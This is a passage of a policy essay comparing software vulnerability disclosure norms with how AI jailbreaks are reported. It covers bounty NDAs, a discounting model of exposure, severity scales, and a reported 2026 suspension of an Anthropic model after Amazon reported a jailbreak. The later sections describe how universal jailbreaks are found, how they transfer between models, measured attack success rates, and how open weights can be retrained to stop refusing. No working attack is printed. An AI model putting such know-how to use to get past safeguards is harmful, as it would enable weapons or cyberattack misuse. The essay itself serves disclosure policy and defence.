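That October, CERT/CC took a middle position. CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq itself that it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It still uses that deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, so a shorter period wouldn't realistically help. But finders without a responsible outlet often feel they have to publish to force the vendor to act. The deadline therefore discourages finders from publishing too early as well as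 vendors from delaying a fix.

CERT/CC can move the publication date or decline to publish a report at all. If a vendor disputes a finding, CERT/CC posts the vendor's statement with its own. Both sides found this compromise easier to accept because vendors got time and a right of reply, and finders got a date that the vendor didn't control. By 2014, vendors had an international standard for handling such reports.

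### A coordinated case: the DNS flaw of 2008

Early in 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to send people to a fake site even when they typed the right name. Most major DNS software had the flaw, so a patch from one company would have revealed it to attackers while other companies' users were still vulnerable.

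Kaminsky reported it privately to a few people, including Vixie. On 31 March, sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's campus, confirmed the problem, and agreed to keep it secret until they could all release fixes on the same day. The embargo held for over three months. On 8 July, the vendors released their patches and CERT/CC published an advisory listing the affected products.

Kaminsky held back the technical details and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before he gave a talk in August. On 21 July one of them correctly guessed the details, and a security company that already knew them briefly posted a confirmation. Attack code was public within days. By then, administrators had had almost two weeks to install the patch. This was less time than Kaminsky wanted, but much better than none.

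In a normal case, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, a researcher submits a report and CERT/CC tries to verify it. CERT/CC may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. Otherwise it contacts the vendor and plans to publish a note 45 days after its first contact attempt, or on another agreed date. Before publication, it generally tells anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable.

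### Google's 90 days

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Before the team was formed, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team calls that older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", although CERT/CC and many others also use the term for disclosure with a deadline.

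Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, though it may allow 14 more days when a fix is nearly ready. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days. Google has rarely made exceptions, extending the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that stayed private for 216 days.

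Between February 2015, when the 14-day grace period took effect, and July 2025, vendors fixed 96.9% of 1,927 flaws within the 90-day deadline or the grace period.

The recent record is weaker. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page for 2026, as of 3 November, lists 63 reports with a known outcome. Vendors had closed 54 of them within 90 days and three more within the grace period, and six were overdue. These figures slightly overstate vendors' performance because they include recent reports that were fixed quickly but leave out recent reports that are still open. Of the 46 reports whose 90 days had already run out, vendors had closed 37 on time and 40 (87%) with the grace period included. The rate was also 87% for the 38 reports that the team tracked from the second half of 2025, according to its *Reporting Transparency 2025*.

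These numbers are small, so a few slow products can change them a lot. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Outsiders can see this because Google lets a team of its own employees publish the delays.

In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero publicly announces, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, which vendor received the report, which product is affected, and when the disclosure deadline expires. It withholds all technical details until later so that the notice doesn't help attackers (Willis, 2025). An equivalent for AI would be a notice that somebody had reported a universal biology jailbreak in a named model on a certain date. The terms of OpenAI's first biology bounties appear to rule out such a notice.

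### Does the threat of publication speed up fixes?

The best-known study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), used records of flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to model how likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment if it hadn't already. Publishing a flaw made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at each moment. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, a vendor that would have taken 50 days on average would take about 20.

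They also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, that open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies, and that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. A second public data set gave consistent results.

That is a large effect, but nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in the study's data from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and the raw curves don't seem to fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. A raw comparison can mislead in either direction. For example, if people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors hurry to fix those, private reporting will seem to speed up fixes more than it does. The model adjusts for severity, so how far to trust its result depends on how well severity scores capture what vendors cared about.

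The study also measured what happened once a flaw was public, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication. There is less evidence on whether that threat works. Vendors' average time to fix flaws reported by Project Zero fell from about 80 days to 52 over the three years to 2021, according to Schoen (2022). But all of those reports carried a deadline, so there is no comparison group, and the team's choice of targets changed over the period. Schoen suspects that vendors treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than others because they know it will publish. That is evidence that the threat works, but it also means that a lone researcher who set the same deadline might get slower fixes.

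Publication probably makes vendors fix flaws faster. Nobody has shown that a 90-day deadline works better than a 45-day one, or that either would suit an AI company. The public can't see how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, so no outsider could repeat the study for AI.

### Zoom and Volkswagen

In March 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh told Zoom about a flaw in its Mac software. A malicious website could add a visitor to a video call, with the camera on, without permission. If the user had deleted Zoom, a component left on the computer could reinstall it.

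Leitschuh gave Zoom 90 days to fix the flaw. Zoom invited him into its private bug bounty, whose terms would have stopped him from publishing even after a fix, and he declined. He and Zoom also disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and Zoom at first decided to keep the underlying feature. He published on 8 July. The next day Zoom released an update that removed the leftover component, and Apple soon removed it remotely from users' Macs. One case can't prove much, but Zoom had defended its design for three months and changed it about a day after customers learned of the flaw.

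In *Volkswagen v. Garcia*, the High Court in London sided with Volkswagen, which had asked it to stop three researchers from publishing a chip's secret algorithm. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two Dutch colleagues had found weaknesses in the chip, which stops a car from starting without the right key. They had warned the chip's maker about nine months before they were due to present the work at a conference in August 2013.

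The researchers had signed no agreement with Volkswagen. They had worked out the algorithm from a program for locksmiths sold online since 2009. But Mr Justice Birss thought the program's makers had probably misused confidential information, and in June 2013 he granted a temporary injunction. He weighed academic free speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The researchers refused to publish a version without the algorithm, and the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

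Two years seems a long delay over one sentence, although carmakers can't replace chips in millions of cars as easily as Zoom could update an app. The case also shows that, at least in England, people who find a flaw can owe a duty of confidence they never agreed to. An evaluator who works from leaked information about a model could face the same argument.

### How bounties lengthened the embargo

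Katie Moussouris and other critics of bounty NDAs accept that a finder should stay quiet for a while, but they object that a bounty can make that silence permanent. CERT/CC and Project Zero announce a disclosure date that the vendor can't veto, but in many private bounties the finder needs the vendor's consent to publish, and the vendor has little reason to give it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that legal scholars have documented how the spread of these NDAs began to erode the older norm.

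Zoom replied in 2019 that such terms were common industry practice for private bounties. That's true but doesn't justify them, and companies have better reasons. Customers may take months to install an update, and a company that gives outsiders early or unusual access needs to trust them with what they see. The company is also paying for the work, and the finder can refuse the money, as Leitschuh did.

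His choice had a drawback, though, and he could make it only because he had found the flaw before signing anything. Finders who need the income or the access don't have the same freedom. When customers are slow to install fixes, a delay of months is justified, with exceptions for unusual cases. Project Zero's extra 30 days provide a roughly similar but shorter delay.

The bounty companies have said less about this. HackerOne runs Anthropic's weapons bounty under this kind of NDA. Cohen and Sherrets, who both work for HackerOne, support a "default to disclosure" for AI flaws, a safe harbor, and a central hub for reports in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, but they don't address the NDAs.

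Some bounty terms also favor the company. People who report ordinary security flaws to Anthropic grant it full rights to use their report, including sharing details with third parties to get a vulnerability fixed. Anthropic needs that right to warn other companies, but the same reasoning would support letting the finder warn them too.

### Contracts that forbid publishing test results

Companies can defend secrecy about security flaws as a way to protect users from attackers, but database companies have also used contracts to suppress performance results that no attacker could use. In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a speed test in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a term to its licence that banned customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Other companies copied the term, which became known as a DeWitt clause.

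Vendors argue that a careless or hostile tester can make any product look slow by setting it up badly. This is a fair worry, and AI developers could say the same about weak elicitation or a faulty scoring script. Some cloud companies now use a less restrictive remedy, letting customers publish benchmarks if they also publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. In 2003, a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from using a clause that told customers not to publish test results or reviews without its consent, because the court found the wording deceptive.

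US lawmakers went further for the software that holds patients' medical records. Some vendors' contracts had discouraged hospitals and doctors from talking about faults, including ones that could injure patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required the health department to end such gag clauses in contracts for certified products, and the department issued its rule in 2020. Vendors could no longer forbid people to discuss a product's security, usability, or their experience of using it. They could still protect some things, such as trade secrets and parts of the software that users don't see.

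The rule's treatment of early testing is the closest precedent for AI evaluators. A vendor could keep testers quiet about what they learned before release, but generally only until the product went on the market. Even before then, the vendor couldn't stop anyone from reporting a safety hazard or a cybersecurity threat to the government. Under a similar rule for AI, Alder could have protected its unreleased model and its trade secrets, but Birch could have said after the launch that the safeguards had failed. Congress has passed no such law for AI models.

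### When AI developers find the flaws

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, so their developers now face Leitschuh's choice on a far larger scale. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 629 of them, as far as it knew. Some of the rest may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without having an outside firm check them first. Outside firms reviewed a separate group of 6,376 findings and judged 94% of them real.

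Anthropic gives maintainers a deadline whether or not they want one. For reports it makes before 1 January 2027, the deadline is 90 days. For reports from that date on, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets targets of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for others. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to take the report to an outside coordinator.

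Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress, and shortens the target to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. It also generally defers to the maintainer on severity. The party with the flaw therefore usually rates it, as in the jailbreak bounties, but a low rating can't keep the finding secret permanently.

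Anthropic justifies the shorter deadlines by saying that people now find the same bug independently more often. The 90-day norm assumed that nobody else was likely to find it in the meantime, but a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up when somebody runs another. Anthropic adds that models can help write the fix. Both points make sense, but unpaid maintainers must still check and release the fix, and most of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

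Anthropic has also struggled to keep to its own timetable. In November it said that some serious flaws had passed their 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have been kinder, but a deadline puts less pressure on vendors who learn that the finder won't always enforce it.

In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the finding's text that doesn't reveal the text itself. When Anthropic publishes the details later, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has changed them. A jailbreak finder could do the same to prove that they had a particular attack by a particular date. Under a strict NDA, even posting the hash might need permission.

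### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give about 50 large companies and other organisations access to Mythos, its strongest model for finding software flaws at the time. At first, members had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May to let members share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. Members still had to follow responsible-disclosure norms, which means allowing time for a patch and withholding details that would help an attacker.

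According to Anthropic, the members themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. This is believable, since a bank has good reason not to reveal the weaknesses in its systems. But the rule also kept information from smaller organisations that used the same software and had no access to Mythos.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. His letter seems to have arrived after Anthropic had begun telling members about the new terms, so it can't fully explain them. Financial regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

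Gottheimer was writing about software flaws, but his principle would also cover jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Anthropic once made a similar argument. It called for developers to tell each other about significant risks in their models in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, and cited coordinated disclosure in software as the precedent. In August 2026, though, its weapons bounty still did not leave finders free to tell other developers what they had found.

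The table compares how three developers act in the two roles. The entry on OpenAI's own discoveries comes from a policy it published in June 2025, which deliberately left the timing open.

| Developer | When it finds a flaw in someone else's software | When someone else finds a jailbreak in its model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Project Zero names the vendor and product within about a week and publishes details after 90 days, or 30 days after a patch | The bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the in-product reporting tools promise no timetable |
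| Anthropic | From January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 or 45 days, with extensions | Weapons bounty: nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix. Cyber channel: publication on an agreed date |
| OpenAI | No default deadline, and OpenAI decides when to publish | Biology bounty: an NDA with no published end date |

OpenAI is the most consistent of the three about timing, since it sets no fixed deadline for the flaws it reports to others or the flaws others report to it. But it decides when to publish in both cases. Google and Anthropic set deadlines for other companies but don't accept the same deadlines for the most dangerous jailbreaks of their own models.

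Part of the gap may be justified, because a jailbreak differs from a software bug in who can fix it and in what an attacker gains. But those differences mainly concern the working attack, which a short notice like Project Zero's wouldn't reveal.

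## Does publishing a jailbreak help attackers more than defenders?

Software security's deadlines assume that publishing a flaw does more good than harm once the vendor has had time to fix it. Keeping a jailbreak secret for longer than that makes sense if four things are true:

1. The attack works, in the sense that it gets useful help out of the model.
2. The people who would misuse it don't already have it.
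3. Publication would hand it to them.
4. The developer won't have blocked it by the time they try it.

If all four hold, publication would be reckless. If one of them fails, publication does much less damage, though it may still do some.

### Does the attack give anyone useful help?

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still produce poor answers. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) called this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, they found that some jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by as much as 92%. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, so relying on the tax to protect the public from the strongest models would be unwise.

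A jailbreak's usefulness to attackers also depends on what they could do without it. After the US government's order over Fable 5, Anthropic tested less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and reported that many of them could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, publishing the jailbreak would have given attackers almost nothing new.

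### How often do other people find the same attack?

Finding a jailbreak is cheap for some models and very hard for others. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model that withstands this test may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks.

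Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 12 on the Google model and about 50 on the OpenAI one for an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single success is far from a universal jailbreak. Still, a secret jailbreak that unlocks one kind of answer probably isn't the only one that does.

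By contrast, someone who spends months finding a universal jailbreak of a well-protected model may well have something that no criminal has. When Anthropic described its newer classifiers in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of them.

Some dangerous people are looking for jailbreaks, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They add that the many universal jailbreaks found in two leading models came from combining simple, already public techniques. Other people could repeat that work.

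None of these figures measures the rediscovery rate, which is how often a second person finds a jailbreak that the first has kept secret. Developers could estimate it from duplicate reports in their bounties, but none seems to have published an estimate. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of a private stockpile of software flaws, estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them within a year. The rate for jailbreaks of a weakly protected model is presumably much higher, since new ones are so easy to find.

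### Transfer between models

Some jailbreaks work on models other than the one they were made for. Attackers are therefore more likely to have a given jailbreak already, because they can develop it on a downloaded model where no developer is watching. Early publication is also more dangerous, because a fix at one company doesn't protect the others' models.

A jailbreak developed on one model can work on others, but success rates vary widely. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) tested attacks developed on small open models against commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's models of that period, but only about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but jailbreaks have continued to transfer. The episode description for CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and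 the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading systems.

Jailbreaks can also keep working on later versions of a model. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. Publication had given the developer a warning and an example, but the later model was still vulnerable.

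### Models that nobody can recall

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't fix the copies already in circulation. If someone who found a jailbreak waited for the developer to fix those copies, they would never publish it.

Permanent secrecy protects less here, even if it seems more attractive. Someone with the weights and some technical skill can train the model to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. A published jailbreak mainly helps people who lack that skill or who use the developer's hosted version, which the developer can still protect.

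A summary of the weakness is useful even when the current release can't be fixed. Businesses can use it to decide against building on the model, and the developer can use it to decide what to repair before the next release. FAR.AI's success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro serve both purposes without supplying a prompt.

### How quickly can a developer block a reported jailbreak?

A developer can often block a known attack within days or weeks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no safeguard would stop every attack, so they studied how well a developer could react to new jailbreaks. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each kind. They then used the variations to retrain the classifier that screens users' requests.

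The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, meant to imitate attackers who adapt, by a factor of just over 15. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12% when the classifier was trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it was trained with the full set of variations. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

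These are good results, but the gap between 240 and 15 shows that an attacker who knows the old prompt can use it as a starting point for new ones. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after it happened. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, which gives the developer time to notice.

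Newer work supports the same conclusion. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that established classifiers stopped as few as 12% of attacks of kinds they had not been trained on. Its own system, which learns from unfamiliar attacks, reached 100% within a median of two updates.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a live product, a small classifier sold by the security company Sangfor. Sangfor's staff used to take a few days to a couple of weeks to deal with a new threat. Since April 2026, a largely automated system has done it in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats by itself. Some of these threats were new harmful topics rather than jailbreaks. The system also needs at least 30 examples of each technique, more than one person reporting a jailbreak would usually send. Retraining a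 small classifier is also easier than changing the safeguards on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The clearest case from a leading developer is Anthropic's fix for Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and announced a new classifier on 30 June, so the fix took at most three weeks, though the company had taken the model offline and was under unusual government pressure. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

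In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its own quick fix is consistent with this, because a developer can block one known technique in days and still have no way to remove the weakness that made it possible.

A fix often does arrive in time if the developer knows about the jailbreak and wants to fix it. A private report gives the developer all the examples it needs. Publication adds pressure. That matters when a company ignores reports, as SpaceXAI seems to have done with Barton-Cooper's, but makes little difference when the company is already working on the problem.

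### When does disclosure favour defence?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked this question about research in general. In their framework, publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, or if they cannot use it. It helps defenders more if it brings more people to work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution can reach everyone who needs it.

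Software flaws often meet these conditions because a vendor can usually write a patch and its customers can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that people in AI had borrowed their conclusions from software security too readily, and that nobody should assume publishing AI research favours defence. Some misuse of AI exploits people instead of code. For example, a software patch can't stop people from believing convincing fake messages written by a model.

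Barton-Cooper and Gleave in effect take the opposite side, because they want developers to adopt the disclosure norms used for software flaws when handling jailbreaks. The research on rapid response supports them. In one respect, a jailbreak of a hosted model is even easier to deal with than a software flaw, because the developer changes the safeguard on its own servers and every user gets the change at once without installing anything.

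Other parts of the framework favour secrecy. Outsiders can't write the fix for a closed model, so publishing a jailbreak brings in less help than publishing a flaw in open-source software. Potential victims can't do much with the information either. A company that learns of a flaw in its email server can switch the server off, but knowing about a jailbreak doesn't help a city protect itself from a biological attack.

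Together, these conditions support telling the developer promptly and publishing something after the fix, but they give much weaker support to publishing a working attack on the first day. Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing about research as a whole, which includes general methods that may stay useful to attackers for years. Their warning applies better to those methods than to a single prompt that a developer can block.

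### A simple model of exposure

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the effect of publishing a jailbreak depends on how quickly the flaw is fixed and how soon attackers would find it themselves.

Suppose that someone reports a jailbreak on day 0 and keeps it secret, and that the developer fixes it on day T. On each day, attackers who don't yet have it find it at a rate r. An r of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance per day, or an average wait of 100 days. The chance that attackers have found it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over every day until the fix gives the expected number of days on which attackers have a jailbreak that still works:

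**expected exposure = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r**

If someone instead publishes the jailbreak on day 0, attackers have it immediately and the exposure is simply T.

| What happens | Expected days of exposure at r = 0.01 | At r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, fixed on day 180 | 97 | 15 |
| Secret, fixed on day 60 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Secret, fixed on day 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Published on day 0, fixed on day 10 | 10 | 10 |
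| Secret, never fixed (first year only) | 268 | 59 |
| Published on day 0, never fixed (first year only) | 365 | 365 |

At the higher rate of discovery, publishing a jailbreak immediately and fixing it on day 10 gives attackers far less time than keeping it secret while the developer leaves it unfixed for six months. But this is only because we assume that publication speeds up the fix. If the developer would also fix a privately reported jailbreak in 10 days, secrecy is much better, because it gives attackers only half a day.

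If publication would bring a fix on day 10, publishing immediately is better only if a secret fix would take longer than about 48 days at r = 0.01, or about 145 days at r = 0.001. The Arora study of software patches suggests that publication speeds up fixes, but nobody has measured the effect for jailbreaks.

If no fix ever comes, secrecy always reduces exposure in this model, by an amount that depends on r. A year of secrecy prevents about 97 days of exposure when attackers would find the jailbreak soon anyway, and about 306 days when they probably wouldn't. The case for long secrecy is therefore strongest when the flaw is hard to find and the developer can't fix it.

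The RAND estimate for software flaws gives an r of about 0.00016, well below either value in the table. At that rate, even a 180-day fix leaves only two or three days of expected exposure. A finder has little reason to rush if they think their jailbreak is as hard to find as those flaws, but good reason to if they found it in an afternoon.

The model counts a day on which one criminal has the jailbreak the same as a day on which ten thousand do, which makes publication look better than it is. It also ignores the severity of the harm, so a jailbreak for rude jokes counts the same as one for nerve agents. It assumes that a fix is complete, that r stays constant and that the jailbreak affects no other company's AI. Finally, it includes only one benefit of publication, a faster fix, and leaves out others, such as helping other developers prepare.

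### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers also have to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first. Anthropic is drafting a scale for cyber jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with five levels from none (CJS-0) to critical (CJS-4). Its four axes cover most of the factors used to argue for secrecy.

| Axis | A jailbreak scores high if | What this means for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Its answers would speed up even expert attackers | There is something worth hiding |
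| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | One leak would do more damage |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs little skill and few attempts | More of the people who read it could use it |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public or very easy to find | Attackers probably have it already |

No axis covers whether a fix is available, but graders may raise the level by hand if the developer can't block the jailbreak soon. They may also raise it for a single very dangerous output, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

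A score can also change over time. In the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 rates CJS-0 today because the available alternatives have changed, even though the model does the same thing.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, and help with a basic database attack taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

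Keeping hacking techniques secret therefore stops protecting anyone once a weaker model can do the same thing without a jailbreak, even if there has been no fix.

The discoverability axis causes a problem because a finder's silence lowers the score, which may lower the priority of the fix. In the exposure model, silence keeps r low, but a lower priority may make T longer. Suppose a quiet report at r = 0.001 waits 180 days for a fix, while the developer fixes a public one in 10. The expected exposure is then about 15 days for the quiet report and 10 for the public one. The developer could avoid this by using discoverability to decide what needs immediate attention and the other three axes to set the final deadline.

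Unlike Anthropic's draft, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many developers a jailbreak affects, up to five, and bases a quarter of its 10-point score on that count. A jailbreak that works on five developers' models therefore scores two points more than one that works on a single developer's models, before counting the number of models. Counting developers seems right, given how often jailbreaks transfer.

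In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System used in software security. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

### Publishing a summary, a method or a dangerous answer

The case for secrecy is weakest for a **summary finding**, such as "a tester got past this model's biology safeguards in March", because it doesn't reveal the attack. It does tell attackers that a jailbreak exists, though, and experts can work out a secret from a hint, as they did with the DNS flaw of 2008. In the exposure model, suppose that an early announcement doubles the rate of discovery while the developer takes 60 days to fix the flaw. Expected exposure rises from 1.8 days to 3.5 if the jailbreak is hard to find,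 and from 15 to 25 if it is fairly easy. The finder can avoid this extra exposure by waiting for the fix before announcing. Gray Swan already publishes results for 78 model releases while keeping its test questions private.

Keeping the **method** secret makes sense until the affected developers have blocked it, and probably for a while longer, because a fix works less well against variations of the method. Developers could use the extra time to test their fixes against variations they create themselves.

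But permanent secrecy about methods would hurt defenders too. Peng and colleagues tested their defence on kinds of jailbreak that other researchers had already published, and *AdaptiveGuard* used ten known ones. Ming and colleagues write that Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from customers, internal testing, recent papers and security forums. If every finder had signed an NDA like those in the weapons bounties, smaller companies and universities would have much less to build their defences on. They need examples at some point, though not necessarily the full working attack on the day someone finds it.

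Once a **dangerous answer** leaks, it doesn't matter how quickly the jailbreak is fixed, because the instructions stay useful unless they describe a software flaw that the software's maker can patch. Defenders also gain little from reading a biological answer, since most of them couldn't judge it and would learn more from a specialist's opinion of its accuracy. The specialist can also say whether the answer only repeats what is in a textbook, in which case attackers already have access to it.

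## Who should be told first: the developer, the government, rivals or the public?

Someone who decides not to publish a jailbreak still has to choose whom to tell and in what order. In June 2026, Amazon told Anthropic and the US government about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and by the end of that week Anthropic had taken its two strongest models offline for every customer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

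Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government hadn't objected.

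Amazon's researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, supplies much of its computing power, and also develops its own models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, though Kahn (2026) found it unclear when Amazon first made contact or why it was testing the safeguards. The model came out on a Tuesday and officials heard about the jailbreak that Thursday, so Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the government was involved.

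On that Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that Amazon shared its report with officials that night and that at least five other companies, which it didn't name, called officials by Friday morning. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then called a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

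Sources gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without further details. Herrera and Nolan's source on Anthropic's side also said the company had no earlier warning.

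The Commerce Department's formal order came at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m. President Trump had approved the decision, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

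David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the administration's side on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. He said the government had therefore acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

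The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If the *Post* is right, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

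Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocked nearly all uses of the reported technique. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the Commerce Department's own specialists at CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards, which had prompted the department's order.

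### Who had Amazon's report?

| Who | How they got the report | What they did with it | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its researchers wrote it | Told Anthropic and the government | Whether the jailbreak worked on the live model |
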